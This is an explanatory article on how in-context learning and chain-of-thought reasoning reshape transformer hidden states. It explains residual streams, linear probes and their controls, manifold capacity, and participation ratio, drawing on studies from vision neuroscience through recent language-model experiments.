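# The geometry of in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning in transformers

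## What are in-context learning and chain of thought, and why study their geometry?

In-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning are two abilities of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In-context learning means adapting to a task using material in the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains a few worked examples, the model continues the pattern. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. On some problems, models answer correctly far more often when they write one. Neither ability requires changing the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use.

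Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and reworks that list layer by layer. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the lists for many inputs form a cloud of points with a size, a shape and a position relative to other clouds. One line of research tries to explain in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning by the geometry of these clouds. Many of its tools come from computational neuroscience, where researchers analyze similar data recorded from populations of neurons.

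### From a prompt to the next word

A sensible continuation of the prompt "Review: I loved it. Sentiment:" is "positive". Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation that follows in a decoder-only transformer, the GPT-like design that predicts each token from the ones before it. An embedding matrix supplies one vector per token. At this point, the vector for "loved" contains no information about the words around it.

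The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads, and at the final colon of the prompt each head compares the colon's vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ with the vector $\mathbf{h}_j$ of every token so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the tokens' information in those proportions:

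$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{h}_i W_{QK}\,\mathbf{h}_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{h}_j W_{OV}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are learned weight matrices and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The head can move information about "loved" to the colon. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

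Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for position $i$ and layer $l$

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\,l} = \mathbf{h}_i^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{FFN}_i^{\,l}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one block adds available to later blocks, unless one of them cancels it.

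*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists a version with 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The full model has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and hidden states of 12,288 numbers each. If the sentiment prompt splits into eight tokens, the smaller model computes 256 hidden states to predict the next word.

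The model computes its prediction directly from only one hidden state, the last layer's at the final colon. The output layer, or unembedding matrix, holds one vector $\mathbf{u}$ for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the hidden state with a token's vector, such as $\mathbf{u}_{\text{positive}}$ or $\mathbf{u}_{\text{negative}}$, gives that token's score. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

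### New behaviour from the same weights

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction ("Decide whether the review is positive or negative") or with demonstrations, which are input-output examples. Brown and colleagues count both as in-context learning. They call the setting zero-shot if the prompt has only an instruction, one-shot if it has one demonstration, and few-shot if it has more, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

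Demonstrations can also set up conventions that no instruction mentions. If "Review: The plot dragged. Sentiment: blue. Review: A joy throughout. Sentiment: green." is added to the start of the earlier prompt, a capable model will tend to continue with "green", even though the final review and the model's weights are unchanged.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Suppose someone adds 2 boxes of 3 books to a shelf of 5 books. Asked for the total, a model could answer "11" directly. With a chain of thought, it first writes "2 boxes of 3 books make 6 books, and 5 plus 6 is 11". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited such text by including reasoning between the input and output of each demonstration. With eight of these demonstrations, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters,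 reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Nye and colleagues had earlier used "scratchpads", which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as intermediate computations aimed particularly at programs. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough without demonstrations, and developers now train many models to reason in writing by default.

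Chain of thought can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model, nested true-or-false expressions five levels deep. The model answered 99.2% correctly with a chain of thought and 59% without one, where guessing would yield 50%.

The source of this new competence is puzzling. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, presents in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge that the model acquired in training. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the activation, and Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one from training. (Some researchers have since looked for recognition in the form of a task vector, a direction or average hidden state that encodes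 which task the prompt calls for.) There is behavioural evidence for both. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell, across 12 models and a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out an answer. But this cannot be the full explanation. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, labelled sentences by rules that mostly matched no familiar category, and accuracy still rose with the number of examples, at least for the easier rules. A model could hardly do that without learning how the inputs and labels were paired.

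The transformer architecture narrows down how demonstrations can affect a prediction. The output layer is a fixed function of one hidden state, so demonstrations can change the prediction only by changing that hidden state, which they reach through attention. A chain of thought also acts through attention and hidden states. Each token the model writes is added to its input and gets its own hidden state at every layer, which all later tokens can attend to. The model can therefore use many passes through the layers to reach an answer, rather than the single pass available for an immediate answer.

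So the hidden states must change, but it takes experiments to establish how. Demonstrations might move the hidden states for positive reviews away from those for negative ones, or they might leave the two groups exactly as separable as before and only turn them towards the directions the output layer responds to.

### Clouds of points and flat boundaries

If an experimenter runs a thousand reviews through the same prompt and records the hidden state at the final colon, at layer 20, for each one, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the result is a thousand points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points that share a label form a class manifold. In this literature, "manifold" usually means the finite cloud of points itself rather than, as in mathematics, a smooth surface from which the points may have been sampled.

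A flat boundary in such a space is called a hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line on a page or a plane in a room. It consists of the points $\mathbf{h}$ for which $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b = 0$, where the vector $\mathbf{w}$ sets its orientation and the number $b$ sets its offset. Two clouds are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one cloud entirely on each side. Clouds can be distinct without being linearly separable. For example, if one cloud forms a ring around another on a page, no straight line separates them.

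Flat boundaries deserve the attention because a transformer applies them itself. The model prefers "positive" to "negative" when

$$\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{\text{positive}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{negative}}) > 0$$

and this inequality describes one side of a hyperplane. (Models such as Llama 2 first divide the vector by its own root-mean-square size, but dividing by a positive number cannot carry a point across this boundary.) The same holds further down. As Elhage and colleagues stress, each attention and feed-forward block starts with a linear projection of the residual stream, that is, with a matrix multiplication. A distinction that a flat boundary can capture is therefore available to the very next weighted sum. For a ring around a cluster, some nonlinear step has to reshape the points first.

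The model can answer wrongly even when the classes are perfectly separable, because the output layer's boundary has a fixed orientation and the classes may be separable along a different direction. Separability alone is also weak evidence, because in thousands of dimensions a hyperplane can split almost any small set of points under almost any labelling. Researchers therefore use graded measures, mainly the accuracy of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) and manifold capacity, which they compute from the geometry of the clouds without training a classifier.

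### Untangling, from the visual cortex to language models

This way of thinking goes back to a problem in vision. A single face casts endlessly many images on the retina as its position, pose and lighting vary. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) describes the activity of the retina's roughly one million output neurons as a point in a space of one million dimensions. All the images of one face, Joe's, form a curved surface in this space, and all the images of another, Sam's, form a second. The two surfaces do not touch, but they lie together like two crumpled sheets of paper, so no hyperplane can separate them. The retina's activity contains the information that distinguishes Joe from Sam, but not in a form that a hyperplane can use. On this account, the brain recognizes a face by transforming the representation in stages until a hyperplane can separate the surfaces,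 which DiCarlo and Cox called untangling. They preferred hyperplanes because a biological neuron can implement one by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs, a reason that carries over well to transformers.

DiCarlo and Cox's main evidence came from recordings in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway for object recognition. Linear classifiers could decode an object's category from about 200 neurons there within 300 milliseconds, even when the object's position and size changed. More powerful nonlinear classifiers did little better, and the same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, an early stage of the pathway. The comparison is persuasive evidence that object categories become easier to separate linearly between V1 and inferotemporal cortex, although the V1 data were simulated. DiCarlo and Cox did not claim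 to know how the brain performs this untangling.

Artificial networks made the idea easier to test, since an experimenter can record every unit. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) followed ImageNet photographs through image classifiers such as AlexNet. Object classes became easier to separate through the layers, especially in the last ones. The clouds also shrank. Their effective dimension fell from above 80 in early layers to about 20, and their radius relative to the distance between clouds fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. A network with the same architecture but random weights showed very little of this, so the effect comes from training.

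Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, found the same pattern for spoken words, while information about the speaker faded. When they trained one of their networks to identify speakers, the words did not become more separable, which links untangling to the training task. They also observed untangling over the time steps of a recurrent network, an early case of tracking geometry along a sequence as well as through layers.

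In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues (2020) applied the method to transformer language models, including the first GPT and BERT, a model trained to predict masked words. They collected 50 occurrences each of 80 frequent words. When the word was masked and the model had to predict it, the clouds for different words became more separable through the layers, as did the clouds for parts of speech. When the word was visible, the trend reversed. Separability was highest at the embedding, which has a distinct vector for each word, and fell as context gave every occurrence its own hidden state. Whether separability increases with depth therefore depends on whether the model still has to work out the label or can read it from the input.

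### Across layers, examples and tokens

Training had already shaped all the classes in these experiments, from faces to parts of speech. In-context learning and chain of thought raise the possibility that the arrangement of the clouds also changes while the model is in use. Tests of this differ in what they hold fixed. Mamou and colleagues fixed the prompt and the token and compared layers. Xiong and colleagues always read the final layer and tracked the clouds as demonstrations accumulated in the prompt, up to several hundred. Chun and colleagues followed the hidden states across the tokens that the model generates, and they point out that researchers have studied this change much less than change across layers.

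A result on one of these axes need not carry over to another. For example, if separability rises from layer to layer within one token, it may or may not rise when a fiftieth demonstration is added. Chains of thought are also hard to compare because two of them seldom reach the same step at the same token. To address this, Chun and colleagues prescribed a strict output format and compared hidden states only at fixed markers in it, such as the colon just before a result. The strict format makes the model reason in a more regimented way than it otherwise might.

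This kind of work needs access to hidden states, which companies that offer a model only through an interface do not normally provide. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between about 1 and 30 billion parameters. Xiong and colleagues used eight of them, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Chun and colleagues used models with 7 to about 20 billion. Outside researchers mostly cannot check whether the largest commercial systems have the same geometry.

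## How is the separability of representations measured?

Testing whether demonstrations or written reasoning make classes easier to separate requires comparing the same classes under two conditions, using a graded measure. Studies use the accuracy of a linear probe, manifold capacity, or both. Researchers often also report the size and dimension of each class's cloud of representations, which help explain why capacity is high or low.

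### Linear probes

From a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, a linear probe computes a probability for each label,

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}),$$

and training adjusts the matrix $A$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ to fit the known labels. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on hidden states from new inputs. If a probe at layer 20 gets the sentiment of 95% of new reviews right, a flat boundary at that layer has most of the positive reviews on one side and most of the negative ones on the other.

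The accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the hidden states. Chun and colleagues list the choices that affect it: the penalty on large weights, the training algorithm, the stopping point, the treatment of classes of unequal size, and the split between training and test data. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, and a probe can reach that whether the two clouds are barely separated or far apart.

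A more serious problem is that a probe can do well on the hidden states of a model that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from the hidden states of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. One LSTM was untrained, with random weights. Its classifiers came within 3 percentage points of the accuracy of those for the best trained model, and within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags. When the classifiers for the untrained LSTM were given only 1% of their training data, they did worse than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

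Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were memorising which combinations of words go with which tags. A classifier with enough examples can do this even with a random network, because the network still passes on the identity of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word, and these did better on the random network's representations than on those of any trained network. The study's classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and were not linear, although Chun and colleagues cite it as evidence against linear probes.

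Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested linear and nonlinear probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. On hidden states from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, as its 71.2% score shows.

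Selectivity can reverse a conclusion drawn from accuracy. Probes on ELMo's second layer are less accurate (96.6%) than probes on its first (97.2%) and barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network (96.3%). But the second layer's selectivity is 31.4 points, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity because it is easier to read there. They also found that restricting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10 raised selectivity on the first layer to 33.0 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

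Accuracy on control tasks depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly isolate the probe's contribution. Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on them dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the method as a standard check. A good control targets the shortcut that a probe is likely to take. In a chain of thought, one shortcut is position, because a probe could work out how far along the chain a hidden state comes from and predict the usual success rate there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the success and failure labels among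 hidden states at the same position. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5. These margins are large, so position cannot explain the probes' success.

Controls sometimes reveal no problem with a probe's result. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes read the parity of a sequence (whether a count is odd or even) with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on labels from other sequences stayed within 0.2 points of 50%.

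### How many points can a hyperplane split?

Manifold capacity avoids training a probe. It goes back to a counting problem: if $P$ points in $N$ dimensions each get one of two labels at random, how likely is it that a hyperplane through the origin separates the labels? Cover showed that, of the $2^P$ possible labellings, a hyperplane can produce

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

as long as every set of $N$ or fewer points is linearly independent. Four points in two dimensions allow $2(1+3) = 8$ of the 16 labellings. If there are no more points than dimensions, every labelling works. For instance, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, analysed 500 test sentences with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Unless those points happen to be linearly dependent, a hyperplane can split them in any way at all.

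At $P = 2N$, exactly half of the labellings are separable, and in high dimensions this fraction falls sharply as $P$ passes $2N$. In 100 dimensions, more than 99.9% of the labellings of 150 points are separable, but only about 0.1% of the labellings of 250 points are. The capacity of a hyperplane is therefore 2 points per dimension.

Gardner, a physicist, extended the result to hyperplanes that must keep a minimum distance from every point, the margin $\kappa$. The capacity $\alpha_0$ then follows from

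$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)} = \int_{-\infty}^{\kappa} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t-\kappa)^2\,dt.$$

With no margin, the integral is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, which matches Cover's result. With a margin equal to the typical distance between a point and the hyperplane, the capacity falls to about 0.52.

### From points to clouds

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaces single points with clouds of points. Each cloud gets one label, and the hyperplane has to keep the whole cloud on one side. Capacity is then the largest number of clouds per dimension that a hyperplane can separate under random labels.

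Two extreme cases bound the answer. If the clouds shrink to points, the capacity is 2. If instead each cloud extends without limit in $D$ directions, the hyperplane must run parallel to all of them. $P$ clouds then use up $PD$ dimensions and leave $N - PD$ in which to separate them. Setting $P = 2(N - PD)$ gives $P/N = 2/(1+2D)$, so that

$$\frac{2}{1+2D} \le \alpha \le 2.$$

For ten-dimensional clouds this range runs from 0.095 to 2, which is too wide to be very useful. Chung and colleagues narrowed it using methods from statistical physics. They gave each cloud an anchor point, which represents the cloud's contact with the best hyperplane and moves around the cloud as the other clouds change orientation. The anchor radius is the typical size of the region this point covers, and the anchor dimension is the number of directions it covers. A cloud of any shape has nearly the same capacity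 as a ball with that radius and dimension.

This theory assumes random labels, randomly oriented clouds, and very many clouds and dimensions. An experiment with two clouds, one for true statements and one for false, is far from meeting these assumptions. *Neural Manifold Capacity Captures Representation Geometry, Correlations, and Task-Efficiency Across Species* (Chou, Arend and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that accounts for correlations between clouds. Chun and colleagues take the formula they use from this line of work.

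### Calculating capacity

For recorded data, it helps to ask how few dimensions would be enough. Suppose an experimenter projects the clouds onto a random subspace. If the subspace has many dimensions, the clouds stay separable, and if it has few, they run into each other. The number of dimensions at the changeover is $N^*$, and the capacity is the number of clouds divided by it:

$$N^* = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}}\,\big\lVert \Pi_{\mathcal V}(\mathbf{t}) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{P}{N^*}.$$

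The calculation of $N^*$ first multiplies each hidden state by its label, $+1$ or $-1$. This flips one class through the origin, and the classes are separable if all the signed points then lie on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin. The cone $\mathcal V$ contains every sum of signed points with non-negative coefficients. $N^*$ is the squared length of $\Pi_{\mathcal V}(\mathbf{t})$, the point in the cone nearest to a random vector $\mathbf{t}$ with independent standard Gaussian entries, averaged over many draws of $\mathbf{t}$. This average equals the number of dimensions needed to keep the classes separable because a projection makes them inseparable when it sends some non-zero vector in the cone to zero, which is more likely if the cone is wide.

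A few simple cases can be worked out by hand (the results below are calculated directly from the formula and are not published findings). Suppose there are $D$ signed points, all at right angles to each other. If the axes lie along these points, the cone is the region where all $D$ coordinates are non-negative. The point in the cone nearest to $\mathbf{t}$ has the same positive coordinates as $\mathbf{t}$ and zeros in place of the negative ones. Each squared coordinate of $\mathbf{t}$ averages 1, and half of that comes from positive values, so each coordinate contributes 1/2 and $N^* = D/2$. Two classes of $M$ such points each give $D = 2M$, so $N^* = M$ and their capacity is $2/M$.

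If each class has collapsed onto a single direction and the two directions are separated by an angle $\varphi$, the signed points form a flat wedge with an angle of $\pi - \varphi$. Random vectors that land inside the wedge contribute $1 - \varphi/\pi$ to the average, and those beyond its edges contribute 1/2, so $N^* = 3/2 - \varphi/\pi$.

| Arrangement of two classes | $N^*$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
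| 100 points each, all mutually orthogonal | 100 | 0.02 |
| One direction each, almost the same | just under 1.5 | just over 1.33 |
| One direction each, 60° apart | 1.17 | 1.71 |
| One direction each, at right angles | 1 | 2 |
| One direction each, opposite | 0.5 | 4 |

The formula is valid only if the classes are separable. If both classes collapse onto the same point, the signed points lie opposite each other, the cone becomes a line, and $N^*$ is 1. The formula then gives a capacity of 2, the same as for two directions at right angles, even though no boundary can separate the classes. Experimenters therefore need to check separability before relying on the capacity.

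Researchers also calculate capacity in different ways. Chun and colleagues apply the formula above to two classes. Kirsanov and colleagues have five classes and separate each one from the other four. They project the data at random, find the dimension at which separation starts to succeed, and divide the number of classes by that dimension. Xiong and colleagues subtract the overall mean, rescale each cloud by the distance of its centre from that mean, and allow the boundary to miss the origin. They then calculate a capacity for each cloud and take the harmonic mean, so one cloud affects the other's result only through the centring. Their values lie roughly between 0.02 and 0.06, with 100 points per class. The first row of the table is a rough reference for these values, since the lowest are about what 100 mutually orthogonal points would give.

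### Radius, dimension and correlation

Clouds are harder to separate if they are large compared with their distance from the origin, or if they spread in many directions. In the theory of randomly placed clouds, according to *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), capacity stays the same as long as $R\sqrt{D}$ does, where $R$ is the anchor radius and $D$ the anchor dimension. Doubling a cloud's radius therefore leaves capacity unchanged if its dimension falls to a quarter. For small clouds with many dimensions, the spread acts like an extra margin of $R\sqrt{D}$, so increasing this product from 0 to 1 cuts the capacity from 2 to about 0.5. In the image classifiers that Cohen and colleagues studied, the radius and dimension both decreased through the layers, which reduced the product from about 12.5 to 3.6.

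Capacity also depends on how the clouds are arranged relative to each other. It falls when the centres of two clouds point in similar directions, as the table shows, but rises when the clouds *spread* in similar directions. For example, if clouds in a 1,000-dimensional space each extend without limit in 10 directions of their own, a hyperplane can separate about 95 of them. If they all share the same 10 directions, the hyperplane only has to be parallel to those, and it can separate $2 \times 990 = 1{,}980$ clouds. Clouds are hardest to separate when they stretch along the line between their centres, because they then extend towards each other.

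Kirsanov and colleagues measure how strongly the directions in which the clouds spread correlate with each other and with the clouds' centres. In several of their experiments, these correlations explained changes in capacity that the size and dimension of individual clouds did not.

### Counting dimensions

A cloud in a 4,096-dimensional space may vary noticeably in only a few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the cloud's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them:

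$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is $k$. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$. Kirsanov and colleagues describe the ratio as roughly the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 to 90% of the variance, and here the first two explain 83%. The rule fails when there is a long tail of small variances. With one variance of 100 and 900 variances of 0.1, the ratio is 3.6, but the first four directions explain only 53% of the variance. A few dominant directions can therefore keep the ratio low even when many smaller ones together account for much of the variance.

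The two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, looks at the cloud up close instead. For each point, it takes the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours and calculates $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points are evenly spread at this small scale, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour then lies within a distance $r$ with probability $(r/r_2)^d$. It follows that

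$$\Pr(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \mu_i}$$

for $n$ points. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% farther.

The two estimates can disagree without either being wrong. Points on a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but a TwoNN dimension of 1, because each small stretch of the circle is nearly a line. A curve that winds through 50 dimensions can have a participation ratio near 50 and still be one-dimensional up close. Chun and colleagues applied both methods to hidden states along chains of thought and got values of around 10 from each.

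Because of these alternatives, "dimension" and "radius" mean different things in different papers. Xiong and colleagues report the anchor radius and anchor dimension, and use the participation ratio only inside a signal-to-noise measure from the theory of few-shot learning. Kirsanov and colleagues define dimension as the participation ratio of each cloud and radius as the largest distance between any two of its points, and average both over the clouds. They chose these simpler measures because anchor measures can be hard to interpret when clouds are correlated. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* explains that anchor measures give more weight to the points that matter for classification, so they can differ from the cloud's own geometry.

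The simpler radius has drawbacks. It is 2 for a ball of radius 1, a single outlier can determine it, and it grows if all the hidden states get longer. Chun and colleagues' capacity does not change in the last case, because lengthening the hidden states does not change the cone.

### The limits of capacity

Capacity measures separability by flat boundaries only. Suppose four hidden states lie at the corners of a square centred on the origin, and opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates the two labels, but the product of the two coordinates determines the label. The formula gives this arrangement a capacity of 1, which doesn't look like a failure of linear separation.

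Language models may well contain such codes. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, the best nonlinear probe scored 92.8% and the best bilinear one 91.0%, even after tuning for selectivity. They concluded that a bilinear probe misses some information about syntax, but the evidence is weak because the nonlinear probe's selectivity was only 3 points.

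Classification capacity does not apply to quantities without classes, such as an object's position or the angle of a line. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) developed a separate theory of regression capacity for these in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*. Researchers use curvature to describe the path that hidden states take through a text, and Dirichlet energy to describe their arrangement on a graph.

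High capacity also does not show that the model uses the separation, since its output layer may apply a different boundary. Linear probes have the same weakness. To establish use, an experimenter has to change the hidden states and see whether the model's answers change. But deleting one direction from the hidden states does not test whether the model needs the information, as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns, because the information may remain readable along other directions.

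Chun and colleagues see an advantage in capacity having no free parameters, regularisation or split between training and test data. This removes the arbitrary choices involved in training a probe, but without a test set, we can't check that the separation extends to new inputs. Mutually orthogonal points have a capacity of $2/M$ under any labelling, including a random one, so a capacity means little without the value for shuffled labels or another condition to compare it with.

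Capacity also depends on the number of points. An extra point can widen the cone but never narrow it, so capacity can only fall or stay the same as the sample grows. With orthogonal points, going from 50 to 100 per class halves capacity from 0.04 to 0.02. *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning*, a study of neurons in animals, therefore draws equal numbers of trials for both classes and averages over 30 draws. The language-model studies use different sample sizes (256 expressions for Chun and colleagues, 100 sentences per class for Kirsanov and colleagues, and 200 trials per condition for Xiong and colleagues), so their capacities could not be compared even if they all used the same formula.

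## Do prompts change the representations or only how they are read?

A prompt can raise a model's accuracy by separating the classes better or by aligning already separate classes with the output layer. Suppose positive and negative reviews form two distinct clouds, but the line from one cloud to the other is at right angles to $\mathbf{u}_{\text{positive}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{negative}}$. A linear probe could tell the reviews apart, but the model would choose between the two words no better than chance. Rotating both clouds by 90 degrees would fix this without making them more separable.

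Readout alignment is how well the output layer matches the directions that separate the classes. The output layer is fixed, so a prompt can improve this match only by changing the representations. The change may move the classes' clouds of representations relative to each other, or only relative to the output vectors.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a prompt selects among the readouts a fixed model already has and cannot enlarge the set of situations the model can tell apart. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition, which counts two situations as distinguishable if the model can tell them apart under at least one prompt. One prompt may still separate classes that another does not.

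### A ceiling on accuracy

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, make the distinction precise. For two labels, $A$ and $B$, and a direction $\mathbf{v}$, they define $S(\mathbf{v})$ as the share of the $n$ hidden states that fall on the correct side of the hyperplane through the origin at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. They then prove that

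$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; S^* = \max_{\mathbf{v}} S(\mathbf{v}), \qquad S(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i \in A : \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i < 0\}\Big).$$

The proof starts with the case where only the two label words compete. The model's accuracy is then $S$ in the direction $\mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B$, which is at most $S$ in the best direction. Other words in the vocabulary can only lower the accuracy. Yang and colleagues name two conditions that together are enough to reach the ceiling: no other word outscores both labels (output alignment), and $\mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B$ points in the best direction (directional alignment). For more than two labels, they prove a similar bound by averaging over pairs of labels.

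The theorem means only that the output layer cannot beat the best linear classifier. This ceiling on accuracy is also uninformative in practice, because each dataset has at most 1,000 inputs and some hyperplane will usually separate the classes perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate separability by training a linear probe on half of the hidden states and testing it on the rest. This is a better measure but not a strict ceiling, since the model's output layer could outperform a probe trained on only a few hundred examples.

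The effect of misalignment on accuracy also depends on how separable the classes are. In an idealised case, suppose the two classes are round Gaussian clouds whose centres lie three standard deviations from the origin, on opposite sides. If the output direction is off by an angle $\theta$, the accuracy of the choice between the two labels is $\Phi(3\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 99.9% with perfect alignment, 93% at 60°, 70% at 80° and 50% at 90°. Accuracy can therefore stay high despite considerable misalignment when the clouds are well separated. Misalignment of up to 90° doesn't reduce accuracy below 50%, so a model with accuracy close to zero must be either reversing the labels or answering with words that are not labels.

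### Instructions, demonstrations and soft prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues wanted sentences with several independent labels and found no suitable dataset, so they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. Each sentence has labels for sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories of each. For example, a sarcastic complaint about a team that keeps fumbling the ball has the labels Anger, Sports and Sarcastic. Most experiments used sentiment, with 500 test sentences and another 500 as a source of demonstrations. The main model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and was not trained to follow instructions.

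As a baseline, the model received only the test sentence, between the words "Text:" and "Category:". The instruction prompt also described the task as text classification and listed the five categories. The demonstration prompt instead put 1 to 40 labelled sentences before the test sentence. The soft prompt, the last method, placed 1 to 20 vectors in front of the input. Training adjusts these vectors to make the correct label more likely while the model's weights stay fixed, and the vectors need not match those of any real token.

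Kirsanov and colleagues measured manifold capacity both on the average hidden state of the sentence's own tokens and on the hidden state of the final token, from which the model predicts the label. The model has to extract the sentiment at the sentence's tokens and then gather it at the final token through attention, and a prompt could affect either step.

| Prompt | Capacity at the sentence's tokens | Capacity at the final token | Accuracy |
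|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Little change from the baseline | Higher than the baseline from about layer 8 onwards | Better than up to 5 demonstrations, worse than more |
| Demonstrations | Higher in early-to-middle layers | Highest of the three | Rises with the number of examples, then levels off |
| Soft prompt | Changes only in later layers | Between the other two, and only in later layers | Better than demonstrations |

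The demonstrations reorganised the hidden states of the test sentence itself, and capacity peaked around layer 12. The clouds for the five emotions filled fewer dimensions and were better arranged relative to each other. Changing the demonstrations' labels made little difference, so the effect seems to come from the example sentences rather than their pairing with labels. Demonstrations without labels would test this more directly.

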